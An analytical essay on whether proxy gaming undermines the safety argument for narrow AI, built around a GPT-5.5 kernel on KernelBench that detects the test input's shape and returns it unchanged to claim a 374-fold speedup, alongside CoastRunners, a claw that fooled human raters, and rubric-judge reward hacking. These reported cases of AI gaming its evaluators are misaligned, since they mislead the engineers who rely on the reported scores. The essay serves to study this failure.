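# Does proxy gaming by engineering optimizers undermine the safety case for narrow AI?

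## The safety argument for narrow AI and how proxy gaming bears on it

Narrow AI is artificial intelligence that is competent at one task or in one small domain, such as playing chess or placing the components of a computer chip. Some researchers who worry about general-purpose AI have proposed building narrow AI instead, arguing that it is safer because a system with one bounded job cannot do much outside that job and people can check its work. Engineers already use AI systems for bounded jobs such as speeding up code for graphics processors, laying out chips, designing circuits and searching for mathematical constructions. A computer program scores each candidate design, and the AI system looks for designs with high scores. Often it finds designs that score well but are no better than earlier ones, or are useless. This is called proxy gaming, and people disagree about how much it weakens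 the safety argument for narrow AI.

### A kernel that returns its input

A kernel is a small program that carries out one computation on a graphics processor (GPU). Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *KernelBench-Verified*, tested seven language models on KernelBench, a set of 250 kernel-writing tasks. In each task the model receives a working implementation in PyTorch, a standard software library for neural networks, and has to write a kernel that gives the same answers faster.

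One task is ReLU, a very simple neural network operation that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The test input is a 4,096 by 393,216 table of random numbers between 0 and 1, so ReLU changes nothing. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote a program that checks whether the input has those dimensions and, if it does, returns it unchanged. The output matched the reference, and the benchmark recorded a 374-fold speedup, the highest that Zhang and colleagues saw on any task. The program failed when they flipped the sign of the inputs.

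An engineer should find the figure suspicious. A kernel that actually computes ReLU in this test has to read 1.6 billion numbers from the GPU's memory and write 1.6 billion back, roughly 12.9 gigabytes of traffic. The GPU, an Nvidia H200, moves at most 4.8 terabytes a second, so the computation must take at least about 2.7 milliseconds. PyTorch's own ReLU already reads and writes the data in a single pass, so another kernel that computes the function can be only slightly faster. The benchmark compares outputs and records the running time, but it does not check that time against the hardware limit.

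The evaluator is the program, simulator or test that scores each candidate. In the kernel example, it compiles the kernel, checks that its output matches PyTorch's to within a tolerance of 0.001, and averages its running time over ten trials. The proxy is the quantity that the evaluator reports and the optimizer maximizes. Here it is PyTorch's running time divided by the kernel's, provided the outputs match. The proxy stands in for the true figure of merit, which is the quality the engineers want in use. They want a fast kernel that computes ReLU on whatever numbers a real network produces, including negative ones, and by that standard this kernel is worthless. Proxy gaming means raising the proxy without a matching gain in the true figure of merit. Researchers usually call it reward hacking when a trained model does it.

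The proxy is not meaningless. On GELU, another common operation, the same model wrote a kernel that runs 8.5 times as fast as PyTorch's because it merges seven separate steps into one, and that kernel passes every extra test that Zhang and colleagues devised. The trouble is that the evaluator gave the empty ReLU kernel a far higher score than the good GELU one. (Over the whole benchmark, a fairer baseline and the extra tests together took GPT-5.5's average speedup from 1.43× down to 0.88×.)

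Zhang and colleagues call the ReLU shortcut deliberate, based on the code. The size check matches the benchmark's input exactly, and for any other size the program runs a real ReLU kernel, so a test that varied only the size would find nothing wrong. This is good evidence that the shortcut fits the test rather than the task. It is harder to infer from the code what the model was "trying" to do, because the standard prompt shows how the test inputs are generated and includes a request for speed.

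The definition of proxy gaming does not depend on settling this. On another task, GPT-5.5 computed a variance with a well-known formula, the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, which saves a pass over the data. The error stayed below 0.0001 on the standard inputs but rose to 0.236 with the inputs tripled, because the formula subtracts two large and nearly equal numbers. This looks like an ordinary numerical mistake that human programmers make, but it still made the code faster by sacrificing accuracy that the evaluator did not measure.

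Both cases are examples of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once someone optimizes it. The effect depends on how hard the optimizer pushes, which is called optimization pressure. Even the mild pressure in KernelBench-Verified can do some harm. Each model writes five kernels per task, and the evaluator keeps the fastest one that passes. If four are honest attempts with speedups near 1 and the fifth passes by returning its input, the evaluator will pick the fifth every time, whether or not the model had any tendency to cheat. The flipped inputs revealed the problem because they were a held-out check, a test whose results never reach the optimizer.

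Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, apply the same law to much more powerful systems. They worry that a small ambiguity in an instruction grows into a serious failure as the system gets more computing power to plan around it. They propose restricting what AI systems are, and narrow AI is one restriction they consider.

### The proposal to build narrow systems instead

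The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues that governments should stop the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and steer the industry toward tools. He describes AI systems by their autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope) and intelligence (competence at tasks). AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is highly intelligent in this sense but has almost no generality. A self-driving car is autonomous but also not general. He sees the serious danger in systems that rank high in all three properties, because they could replace people wholesale and escape human control.

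Aguirre's alternative is Tool AI, a broader category than narrow AI. It includes general models of roughly human ability, narrow systems of any ability, and combinations of the two, as long as people keep guaranteed control. *Engineering the future*, his online chapter on alternatives from Keep The Future Human, gives an example of the least problematic system for each property: an auction-bidding bot, which is autonomous and little else; a small language model, which is general but weak; and the Go program AlphaGo, which is very capable but narrow. Systems strong in two of the properties are more useful but riskier, and he expects that managing them will take major effort.

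Aguirre argues that narrowness makes a system safer because people can predict more about what it will do. A top chess program makes moves that no human could foresee (otherwise the human could beat it), but it only plays chess. A narrow system's results may surprise everyone, but its scope and the sorts of things it does are predictable. A general model can surprise people in all three respects. On this account, the ReLU kernel is an unpredictable result within a perfectly predictable scope, because OpenAI's model wrote a kernel, as the researchers had asked, but the kernel was no good.

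Much proposed policy depends on this distinction. Aguirre would make developers strictly liable (liable without proof of fault) for harm from systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable. A developer of narrow AI could claim an exemption by submitting a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable in a stated use. Under his tiers of regulation, a system strong in only one of the three properties would face no requirements before training but might need an approved safety case before deployment, depending on the risk and the use. If narrow systems are less safe than assumed, these rules would regulate them too lightly.

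Aguirre acknowledges that a tool can be unsafe. He compares a chainsaw with a pet tiger, noting that the chainsaw can certainly hurt its user but lacks the tiger's inherent danger. In a footnote to the Keep The Future Human chapter, he concedes that pushing hard on any one of the three properties tends to raise the other two, so a developer trying to build a very capable narrow system may not end up with a narrow one. He gives driving as an example of a task that looks narrow but requires broad knowledge of the world to do reliably enough. For tools that act on their own, he wants a numerical estimate of the chance of failure and a reason to believe it. Asked whether people can manage such tools at all, he answers "a clear...maybe".

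Engineers have at least one way to limit each property. They can limit autonomy by sandboxing a system, which means running it in a closed computing environment with few ways to affect anything outside. They can limit generality by training a system on less data, or by machine unlearning, a family of methods that suppress a model's ability in a chosen domain. They can limit intelligence by using a weaker model when it is good enough for the task. Unlearning is the least dependable of these methods, because a modest amount of further training often restores the suppressed ability. More importantly for proxy gaming, none of these limits changes how the system is scored. An optimizer that runs in a sandbox, knows nothing outside its task and has no more ability than the task needs will still search for whatever its evaluator rewards.

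Bengio and colleagues mainly propose a "Scientist AI", a system that explains the world and answers questions about it without pursuing goals. They discuss narrow agents only briefly, as a second way of reducing risk. They say that an AI system needs intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the range of actions open to it) for humans to be in danger of losing control, and that removing any one of these reduces most kinds of loss-of-control risk. A narrow agent still has a goal, as a chess program prefers winning to losing, but its developers restrict its intelligence. They do this by training it on limited data for one task or by distilling it from a general model (training a small model to reproduce part of what the large one does). They can also restrict its affordances to its own domain, such as driving a car or running the robotic equipment in a drug-discovery laboratory. A Scientist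 AI could also check each action the narrow agent proposes and block those that might plausibly cause harm.

Bengio and colleagues write that the risks of agency "cannot be entirely eliminated even in narrow AI systems", but that such systems might operate safely if limits on their capabilities make the remaining risk small enough. They warn that several narrow systems could collude. They also require the guardrail to be at least as capable as the system it guards.

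Design optimizers fit awkwardly into this scheme because they are built to pursue a goal, which is to improve the score. Any safety they have must therefore come from their limited intelligence and affordances, and neither limit makes the score a better measure of what the engineers want. Neither Aguirre nor Bengio and colleagues claim that either would. Both are mainly concerned with people losing control of AI, and a narrow system can produce bad kernels while remaining entirely under control.

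### Four premises

When people call narrow AI safe they often mean more than that it will not escape human control. They also mean that it is safe to rely on for its job. That wider argument needs four premises:

1. The system's reach is limited, so that it can act only within its task.
2. Engineers can write down its objective and score it.
3. People can check its outputs before they use them.
4. People can undo its errors.

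Aguirre states the premise of limited reach as predictable scope, and Bengio and colleagues state it as restricted capabilities and affordances. They defend this premise more than any other part of the argument.

Aguirre partly supports the premise about the objective, writing that for nearly any well-defined task "we can probably construct a score" and train a narrow system to beat people at it. He says this to show how capable narrow AI can become, but the safety argument needs the stronger claim that a high score reliably means a good result. Bengio and colleagues are pessimistic about this for agents in general. They compare writing a goal to writing a law, where anyone with enough to gain will look for a reading that satisfies the letter but defeats the purpose. A defender of narrow AI can fairly answer that engineering goals are easier to specify than ethical ones, since anyone can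 write ReLU in one line of code but nobody can do that for the difference between right and wrong.

The idea that people can check outputs before use is mostly a reconstruction. Aguirre asks that humans be deeply involved in what a tool is doing, and the guardrail that Bengio and colleagues describe checks for harm, but that check would not flag a kernel that returns its input. Neither source contains the claim the argument needs, that engineers can tell a good design from a bad one before they rely on it.

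Nor does either source say that the errors of narrow systems can be undone. That premise is inferred from a contrast in both. Bengio and colleagues fear an irreversible loss of control, and Aguirre describes the risks of Tool AI as ones that societies can govern, like those of other powerful technologies. This suggests that mistakes with narrow systems leave time for correction.

The ReLU kernel counts directly against the premise about the objective, on a task where the defender's answer looked strongest. ReLU has an exact definition, but the evaluator scored only the time taken and agreement with that definition on one batch of positive numbers. In KernelBench, a single program sets the score and is the only check on the output, so one gap in its inputs disabled both. It is therefore hard to object that the objective was fine and only the testing was poor.

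The two premises can also fail separately. In three other KernelBench tasks, the check on the output works perfectly, but the objective is not one that any engineer would want met. The PyTorch reference in these tasks returns zeros for every possible input. One of them, for example, forces each number to be at most zero and later forces it to be at least zero. A kernel that skips all the work and returns zeros is therefore always correct, and it can achieve a speedup of 30 to 200 times. Zhang and colleagues dropped these tasks because no amount of extra testing could have caught the problem.

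The ReLU kernel passed the only check in the standard protocol, although a better one was available and easy to run, since flipping a sign is enough. The case shows that people can have a check in place, with an exact reference to compare against, and still pass a program that does no work. It does not show that people are unable to check the outputs of such systems. Anyone who uses the premise that people can check these outputs in a safety argument has to say which check they mean and what it covers.

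Reversibility is barely an issue here, because the kernel was only run in a benchmark and the remedy was to mark it as wrong. If the kernel were in use, reversing the error would depend on checking, since engineers would have to find the error first.

This case does not contradict the premise that narrow AI has limited reach. The kernel took in a table of numbers and returned a table of numbers. It had no effect on anything outside the test, and its worst fault was giving wrong answers for negative inputs. This gives the defender of narrow AI only limited support, because GPT-5.5, which wrote the kernel, is a broadly capable language model working on a narrow task. It is not a specialised optimizer, such as an evolutionary search over circuits or a network trained only to place chip components. The limited reach of the kernel and its test harness is not evidence about the reach of the model.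 The fault in the evaluator, however, does not depend on what writes the kernels. An evolutionary search that searched only over kernel code, and kept the fastest program to pass the same test, would also keep one that returned its input if it ever found one.

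## The case that proxy gaming undermines the argument

People who doubt that narrow AI is safe can use the ReLU kernel to argue that a narrow system is only as good as its evaluator, and that evaluators fail even where engineers can write them most precisely. They can add that the failures should get worse as narrow systems improve. This argument counts against the premises that engineers can score the objective and that people can check the outputs. It doesn't affect the premise of limited reach, because a system that stays within its task can still do the task badly.

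Most of the material comes from a textbook by Dan Hendrycks, a paper on Goodhart's law by Maier, Maier and David, and an essay by Paul Christiano. None of them argues from engineering optimizers to narrow AI as a whole. The full position combines arguments they made for other purposes.

### The argument from the best case

Engineering optimizers have unusually good evaluators. A benchmark can run a kernel in milliseconds, repeat the measurement many times and compare the output numerically with a reference. If proxies fail even under these conditions, they should fail at least as badly for a narrow system that recommends treatments, trades shares or schedules deliveries, where the goal is vaguer and the score measures it less accurately.

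Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, draw a similar contrast for reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. They write that the evaluator, which they call the verifier, is exact in mathematics and code, but elsewhere is a rubric, a learned judge or a hand-written checker. In those other cases, they write, nobody measures how far the verifier is from the true objective, so a rising score could mean either progress or gaming. The ReLU kernel passed a comparison with an exact reference, which suggests that they overstate how exact verifiers are for code.

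*Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (Hendrycks, 2025) gives a reason to expect worse proxy gaming outside engineering: evaluators see only part of a result, for a limited time, and sometimes misjudge what they see. In one experiment, people watched footage of a simulated claw and picked the clips in which it seemed closer to grasping a ball. The claw learned to hover between the camera and the ball, so it only appeared to grasp the ball. A second camera would have exposed this. Engineers testing a kernel can add a similar check by flipping a sign, but a hospital may have to wait years to learn whether a treatment plan lengthens lives.

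Hendrycks's medical example is an American healthcare algorithm that estimated the health risks of 200 million people, using past spending on similar patients as a proxy for health. Black patients had historically received less care, so the algorithm rated them healthier than they were and assigned them half as much care as equally sick patients from other groups. This was a narrow system, and its poor proxy affected patients' care. The example is weaker evidence about gaming, because his account describes no search for loopholes. The designers chose a bad measure, and the algorithm reproduced its bias.

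A simulated traffic system is a more relevant example. Its designers wanted to shorten the average commute where cars join a motorway, but they scored it on mean velocity. The system kept the joining cars off the motorway so that the cars already on it never had to slow down. The evaluator measured velocity correctly, but velocity was the wrong thing to maximize.

### Gaming needs only search

*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, requires that a verifier used in training have no region of wrongly scored inputs that a search can reach, and it defines reward hacking as the failure of that requirement. Under this definition, gaming requires neither an intention to deceive nor an understanding of the evaluator, so narrow systems that lack both can still do it.

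*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) demonstrates this with a contextual bandit, a learner that sees a situation, picks one response and receives a reward, with no later steps to plan for. The verifier accepted correct responses but also some wrong ones, which initially made up 30% of everything it accepted. Training raised both the acceptance rate and the share of accepted responses that were wrong, while the rate of correct responses eventually fell. Because training reinforced whatever the verifier accepted, the learner did not have to recognize these responses as wrong.

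In *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* (2018), David Manheim also concludes that search is enough to produce gaming, but his argument is more general. When a proxy is imperfectly correlated with a goal, choosing the highest scorers also selects for errors in the score, even if nobody is trying to exploit them. He regards this as a mistake of over-optimization, which engineers can manage by limiting how hard a system optimizes or by revising the metric as it goes.

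### Better optimizers search harder

According to Hendrycks, optimization pressure depends on the optimizer's capability, its incentives and the time it has had. His standard example is CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players earn points for hitting targets along the course. OpenAI trained a system to maximize points, and at first this taught it to steer the boat. With further training, it found a spot where it could hit the same three targets repeatedly. It scored highly while crashing into other boats, occasionally catching fire and never finishing the race. The points were a decent proxy while the system played weakly, but became a bad one as it grew stronger.

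Pan and colleagues provided more systematic evidence in a 2022 study, which *CheatBench* (2026) summarizes. Across four domains, they found that stronger optimization can raise the proxy reward while lowering performance on the intended objective.

If gaming grows with ability, it is a problem for the proposal to build narrow AI, because Aguirre's version permits narrow systems of any ability. Much of the proposal's appeal is that people could have superhuman performance at useful tasks without building general AI, but the systems that performed best would also have the least trustworthy scores.

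This does not hold for every score. In Go, winning is both what the program maximizes and what its designers want, so a stronger search plays better Go. Hendrycks himself says that proxies differ in how well they withstand optimization pressure. Better optimizers should game more only if their evaluators contain errors that a weaker search would miss, and how much more is an empirical question.

### From bad scores to loss of control

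*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) tries to connect ordinary errors in machine learning to catastrophe. It begins with the belief that a trained model satisfies the objective its developers gave it, which it calls the Objective Satisfaction Assumption. The paper argues that this is almost never true, because the model has limited capacity, the data are a finite sample and training stops before it finds the best solution. The objective also leaves out part of what the developers intended.

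Mathematical results about strong optimization show that if extreme errors in the score are more common than extreme successes at the true goal, optimizing the score harder eventually becomes useless or harmful. Maier and colleagues argue that developers cannot find this point in advance, because that would require a mathematical description of the true goal, which developers do not have.

Some of this applies to kernels, because a benchmark's test inputs are also a finite sample. But the claim that nobody can locate the breaking point is much less convincing for ReLU than for "good medical care". ReLU has an exact definition, so an engineer can search for inputs where the score and the goal diverge.

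The paper's argument for loss of control requires the agency of general-purpose models as well as proxy gaming. Systems that act over long periods benefit from staying switched on, gaining resources and avoiding correction, whatever their final goal. Optimization therefore favours these behaviours, which Maier and colleagues call convergent instrumental goals, so their proposed limit on optimization applies to general-purpose AI. A network trained only to place chip components can have a misleading score, but nothing in the paper implies that it will resist being replaced. Someone who prefers narrow AI because it is easier to control could accept the whole argument.

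Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes a slower kind of failure. In the first part, "You get what you measure", he argues that machine learning makes easily measured goals easier to pursue by letting people try a huge number of strategies. For example, it is easier to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime. A system scored on complaints and on how safe people feel may suppress complaints and hide police failures.

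He expects people to notice the problems caused by imperfect proxies for a while and fix them with better proxies and ad hoc restrictions. But as the system gets more complex, repairing it becomes too difficult for human reasoning alone. People then use trial and error for the repairs as well, again guided by something easy to measure. This argument seriously challenges the claim that the ReLU kernel was harmless because a researcher flipped a sign and caught it.

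It is less clear that Christiano is talking about narrow AI. Richard Ngo thought he was, and objected in *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI* that narrow systems could not carry out the elaborate manipulation in the examples. Christiano replied in the comments, "I don't think I said anything about narrowness or agency." He confirmed that the systems in the first part have a detailed understanding of the world and adapt their behaviour to achieve goals, which does not describe a chip-placement network. Ngo later added a note to his post accepting that Christiano had not intended the reading he gave.

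Christiano also discussed Facebook's newsfeed, which Ngo had offered as an example of a system that influences the future without being an agent. He said that it steers the world toward political polarization roughly as a toaster steers the world toward more toast. Improving a toaster does not give it growing influence over the future. On this view, a better kernel optimizer would not be the kind of threat he describes either, so his essay is not evidence that specialised optimizers endanger human control. His claim about repairs might still apply to specialised optimizers, depending on whether engineers' repairs actually get harder as the optimizers improve.

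### Is engineering the best case?

Engineering may be both the easiest domain to score and the one with the most optimization pressure, because fast evaluators allow far more search. If a test takes one second, a single machine can score 86,400 designs in a day, whereas a hospital that follows patients for five years might compare a handful of treatment plans in a decade. This extra search is a reason to doubt the assumption, in the argument from the best case, that the field with the best evaluators should have the least gaming.

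An example with invented numbers shows how this can reverse the comparison. Suppose one engineering design in 100,000 exploits a flaw in the evaluator, and a search tries a million designs at random. It will almost certainly find at least one exploit. Now suppose one treatment plan in 100 exploits a flaw in a medical score, and researchers try 20 plans. The chance that they find an exploit is only about 18%, even though exploits are a thousand times more common among the treatment plans. So frequent gaming in engineering does not by itself imply that gaming is more frequent in medicine.

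The argument still supports a more modest conclusion, that an exact task definition does not guarantee a faithful score. So nobody can defend a narrow medical or financial system merely by saying that its task is well defined. And if optimizers search equally hard in two fields, the field with the less faithful score should have more gaming.

The fields may also become more equal than the hospital example suggests. Reinforcement learning needs many scored attempts, and developers who cannot wait for real outcomes can use a faster substitute. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested one such substitute, in which language models judged whether answers to medical and science questions met a list of criteria. The weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a reference panel 76–82% of the time. During training, the scores it gave rose sharply in both fields, while the panel's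 rose much less and then levelled off. A stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the panel 92% of the time and reduced the gaming, but throughout training it still credited answers with meeting criteria that the panel said they had missed.

This is better evidence about vaguely scored fields than any inference from kernels, because it combines heavy search with a loose score. It is still limited, since the experiment trained a language model to answer questions and did not follow what happened to patients. GPT-OSS-120B is substantially more expensive to run than GPT-4o-mini, which helps explain why developers keep using weak judges. A narrow medical system trained this way would have the high optimization pressure of engineering without its exact references.

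Manheim gives another reason to think that engineering benchmarks understate the problem. Acting on a proxy can change how it relates to the goal, as when a government kills birds to protect crops, but the birds had also been eating other pests. Manheim expects such mistakes to appear when systems are deployed, because test environments are usually too well specified to contain them. Making a kernel faster does not change what ReLU computes, but a trading system can move the prices it is trying to predict.

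KernelBench is also hard to call the best case because its evaluator was not very good. A fair test of the best-case argument would use the best evaluator that engineers can reasonably build and measure how much gaming remains. If careful tests remove nearly all of it, the ReLU kernel mainly shows that people should test more carefully. Medicine would still have a harder problem, because it often lacks the exact references that make careful testing easy. Arunkumar and colleagues could predict what kind of gaming a flawed verifier would produce by auditing the verifier and running a short pilot, but only in a setting they had built so that the true reward was exactly computable. If substantial gaming survives good engineering tests, the best-case argument becomes much stronger, but the ReLU kernel alone cannot show whether it would.

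## The case that the argument survives

Defenders of narrow AI can accept most of what its critics say about scores, including that an exact task does not guarantee a faithful score and that stronger optimizers may find more of an evaluator's errors. They argue that narrow AI is safe because a system with limited reach fails in limited ways, and that its safety never depended on perfect objectives. For example, an optimizer that games its score when writing a kernel produces a slow or wrong kernel, which someone can throw away.

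Engineers also worked with imperfect proxies long before AI. An aircraft company might optimize a wing in a simulator, but it then tests the wing in a wind tunnel and in flight before selling the aircraft. If the wing does well in the simulator but badly in the tunnel, the engineers fix the wing, and perhaps the simulator too. On this view, flipping the signs of the ReLU kernel's inputs was an ordinary engineering test of the same kind, and the kernel failed it.

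### Local, visible and correctable

The defence is that gamed results are local, visible and correctable failures. Any one of these three claims could be false while the others are true.

A failure is local if the damage stays with the bad design and whatever directly uses it. The claim that proxy gaming causes only local failures would be false if bad designs often spread into many products before anyone tested them properly, or if optimizers raised their scores by interfering with things outside the task, such as the computer that runs the test. *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which proposes language models trained for a single domain, treats that restriction as a deliberate safety feature. Its example is a structural analysis model that cannot handle questions about anything else, and so is less likely to give confident wrong answers to unfamiliar problems. But the restriction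 does not prevent gaming inside the domain, such as a beam design that scores well by exploiting a flaw in the physics simulation.

A failure is visible if people find it before it does serious harm, using checks that are practical and that they do run. A test that someone could think of only afterwards does not count. The claim that failures from proxy gaming are visible would be false if gamed designs regularly passed the usual checks and then did harm that nobody traced back to them.

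Proxy gaming is correctable if engineers can withdraw the bad design and repair the evaluator so that the optimizer stops producing others like it. It is not correctable if they cannot recall the design, or if every repair sends the optimizer to another flaw that is equally bad and harder to find. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) gives some support for the claim that it is correctable. It says that engineers can test a narrow system in isolation and replace it with a better one without redesigning the pipeline around it, and that they can characterize and certify the system's behaviour, but only for inputs that resemble its training data. That condition is hard to meet when the evaluator is itself a trained network, such as one that predicts a chip's speed from its layout, because a search for the highest scores tends to lead to unusual designs, where the network's predictions are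 least reliable.

### Measurements too expensive to train on

Ngo misjudged which systems Christiano had in mind, but much of his reply still works as a defence of narrow AI. He begins with two default expectations about new technology. The first is that it usually does much more good than harm. He points out that Google search mainly optimizes for things that are easy to measure, yet it has given people far better access to information. The second is that people stop uses of technology that are bad for humanity. He considers this less reliable, since plenty of harmful uses continue, but he expects unprecedented support for stopping an unprecedented harm.

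Ngo also doubts that competition would force companies to rely on systems they distrust. The biggest technology companies have large cash reserves, and governments already regulate finance and healthcare to prevent much smaller risks than the ones Christiano describes.

For engineering optimizers, the most useful part of the exchange is Ngo's distinction, in the comments, between measurements that can be used as feedback in training and those that take too much time or effort for that but can still be used to judge a system once it is in use. Many more things can be measured in the second way, and a system that has never trained on a measurement has had little chance to learn to game it. Ngo expected whole academic disciplines to study the effects of the most powerful AI systems. He thought the optimization pressure to fool these studies would be weak, because finding strategies that worked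 would take years of trial and error.

Christiano agreed that the distinction was useful but expected a smaller gap between cheap and expensive measurements. Developers want systems that do well on the expensive measurements, so they will look for ways to train for them. He thought it realistic, for example, to collect 10,000 historical examples of year-long plans. In his view, both kinds of measurement are basically the same kind of thing, and people really want something else.

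Both were arguing about much more capable systems, largely from intuition, but their disagreement also applies to kernels. If engineers add the flipped inputs to the benchmark, the search will select kernels that pass them, so the engineers will need another held-out check, which is easy to write for ReLU. Ngo's argument is strong wherever people can keep producing new checks faster than the optimizer learns to pass the old ones, and weak elsewhere.

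### Gradual deployment

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the way organizations adopt technology protects against badly specified goals, because a system has to perform reliably in less critical settings before it gets access to consequential decisions. Their example is a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it took the request literally, it might ignore traffic laws or try to steal the paperclips, and its owners would immediately shut it down and redesign it.

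They apply similar reasoning to the CoastRunners boat and other systems that maximize one score over a long period. They expect such systems to be "more ineffective than they will be dangerous" in open-ended real settings. On this view, a system that games its score is mostly a bad product that people will stop using.

The robot is an easy case, though, because theft looks like a failure, whereas the ReLU kernel looked like the best kernel in the benchmark. The same essay gives a closer example, a tool that the software company Epic built to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool appeared highly accurate in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in validation it could recognize patients whom doctors had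 already diagnosed. This is arguably proxy gaming, since training raised the validation score by using information that would not be available in real use.

Narayanan and Kapoor use the case to explain why AI spreads slowly in safety-critical work. In the same case, a narrow system passed the test that should have kept it out of hospitals. People noticed the failure, which fits the claim that failures are visible, but they noticed it only after doctors had begun using the tool on patients.

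How quickly people notice also depends on the field. The essay contrasts transport, where it is fairly easy to blame an accident on a faulty product, with social media, where researchers still disagree about which harms the recommendation systems cause. A kernel that crashes or returns obviously wrong numbers is more like transport, but one that slightly degrades a large neural network's accuracy might be more like social media.

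AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes several parts of the essay, including its claim that advanced AI will spread slowly. Much of that dispute concerns superintelligence, but the speed of adoption matters for ordinary optimizers too. Regulators can hold back a medical device for years, whereas a programmer can start using a faster kernel on the day it appears. The argument from gradual deployment is therefore weaker for software than for aircraft or medicine, unless the companies that use the software impose similar delays.

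### Easy and shaky verification

The defence is most convincing when outputs are cheap to check. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, compare the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying the result. They place tasks that are cheap to automate and affordable to verify in the "Safe Industrial Zone". If a task is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify, they place it in the "Runaway Risk Zone", because companies still have an incentive to deploy the system.

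They also distinguish between easy and shaky verification. Their examples of easy verification are protein folding, where researchers can compare a predicted shape with one measured in a laboratory, and mathematical proofs, where a proof checker can check a formal proof line by line. Their examples of shaky verification are collateralized debt obligations, which are securities built from bundles of loans, and thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects. Both passed the checks of their time, and their worst faults emerged after many people had relied on them.

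Defenders of narrow AI can reasonably say that kernels are easy to verify, since engineers can run a kernel on new inputs and compare the answers with a trusted implementation. But an AI system that only designs drugs is as narrow as one that only writes kernels, and its outputs are much harder to verify. If easy verification is what makes kernel optimizers safe, then narrowness alone does not make a system safe, and the defense covers only narrow systems whose outputs are easy to verify.

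Even easy checks can take too long when there are many of them. Suppose an engineer needs ten minutes to examine a kernel properly and an optimizer produces 1,000 promising kernels a day. Examining each day's kernels would take about 167 hours, a full working day for 21 engineers. Engineers could examine only the kernels they intend to use, or automate the examination, but an automated check can easily become part of the score. Catalini and colleagues also warn against using AI to verify AI, because the two systems may share blind spots and create false confidence.

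### Assurance as part of building the tool

Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, argue that narrow tools are easier to assure because of how people build them. Their preprint, which has not yet been peer reviewed, recommends that police forces choose a narrow tool over a general model wherever a narrow one is viable. To build a face-matching system, for example, developers have to define a correct match, collect labelled photographs and measure the errors. They can then compare error rates between ethnic groups. An officer who receives a match knows roughly how often the tool is wrong and can weigh the match against other evidence. By contrast, an officer who receives a language model's summary of a case may have to redo the work to check it.

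This is a good argument for knowing a tool's error rate. The authors do not claim that it makes narrow tools safe, and they acknowledge that narrow AI has a record of failures in criminal justice. But the argument applies less well to design optimizers. A face matcher handles whatever photographs the police give it, so its average error on similar photographs is informative. A design optimizer selects the highest-scoring candidate, which may have won because of a scoring error, so the evaluator's average error is a poor guide to its error on that candidate.

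Relins and Birks also cite research in which code written by general models passed automated tests but was often unfit for use. They count this against general models, but the tests are partly at fault, and a specialised optimizer could exploit the same tests.

They also insist that a system built on a general model is general, however narrow its task. By that rule, their preference for narrow tools does not support using GPT-5.5 to write kernels. Defenders who adopt the rule can set aside much of the evidence of gaming by language models, but they then cannot count those models' successes as successes of narrow AI.

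### How much the defence needs

A rough formula relates the three claims. Suppose a gamed design does damage at a steady rate r, people take time n to notice it, and they then take time c to correct it. The total damage is r × (n + c). Keeping failures local reduces r, making them visible reduces n, and making them correctable reduces c.

A bad kernel that wastes $1 of computing time an hour costs one team $8,760 a year, and perhaps nobody needs to worry much about finding it. If 10,000 teams use the same kernel and each lose the same amount, they waste $10,000 in the first hour, so a check that was fast enough for one team is far too slow. The formula also leaves out harm that correction cannot undo. When a faulty design could injure someone, people have to find the fault before anyone uses the design.

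So wherever a failure would be serious, defenders need all three claims. A fault confined to one pacemaker can still kill its wearer, so someone must also notice the fault and be able to replace the device.

The formula also implies that if defenders give up the premise that engineers can score the objective, they should expect some gamed designs to pass the checks as well, especially where the checks resemble the score. They then have to rely on limited reach to keep the damage small until someone finds those designs.

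Aguirre, like Bengio and colleagues, defends limits on what a system can do, which are different from limits on where its designs are used. A network that only places chip components can affect almost nothing directly, but a manufacturer may put the chips it helps design into millions of phones. Ngo similarly worried that narrow systems could become very good at emotional manipulation, and that a bug in a single AI system running the electricity grid could cause a disaster, although he expected normal precautions to deal with the grid risk.

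The Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in American share prices, is a more encouraging example. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, people think automated trading played a part. The failure was not local, but it was obvious, and regulators responded with new curbs such as automatic halts in trading. Defenders can fairly say that institutions do learn from failures like this. An essay on language models, *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, is similarly hopeful that plentiful real examples will help researchers make progress on reward hacking, though its author expects the problem to grow where oversight is hard. (The examples are, of course, the ones that somebody noticed.)

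### Where the two views part

Both sides can agree that the ReLU kernel gamed its evaluator and that a simple test exposed it. Their remaining disagreement comes down to five questions:

1. **Which systems are narrow?** If gaming comes mainly from general language models, it may say little about specialised optimizers. If specialised optimizers do it too, limiting a system's competence does not solve the problem.
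2. **Does an exact evaluator close the gap?** Defenders expect careful tests to remove most gaming where the task has an exact definition. Critics expect the score to keep leaving out something that engineers care about.
3. **Do people notice gamed results?** It matters who finds them, how long it takes, and whether the routine checks would have been enough.
4. **Do repairs keep pace with stronger optimization?** Fixing an evaluator might make the next exploit rarer, or it might only make it harder to see.
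5. **Does the harm stay contained?** Even a system that never acts outside its task can cause widespread harm if enough people rely on its designs.

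## Which of the optimizers that game their scores are narrow

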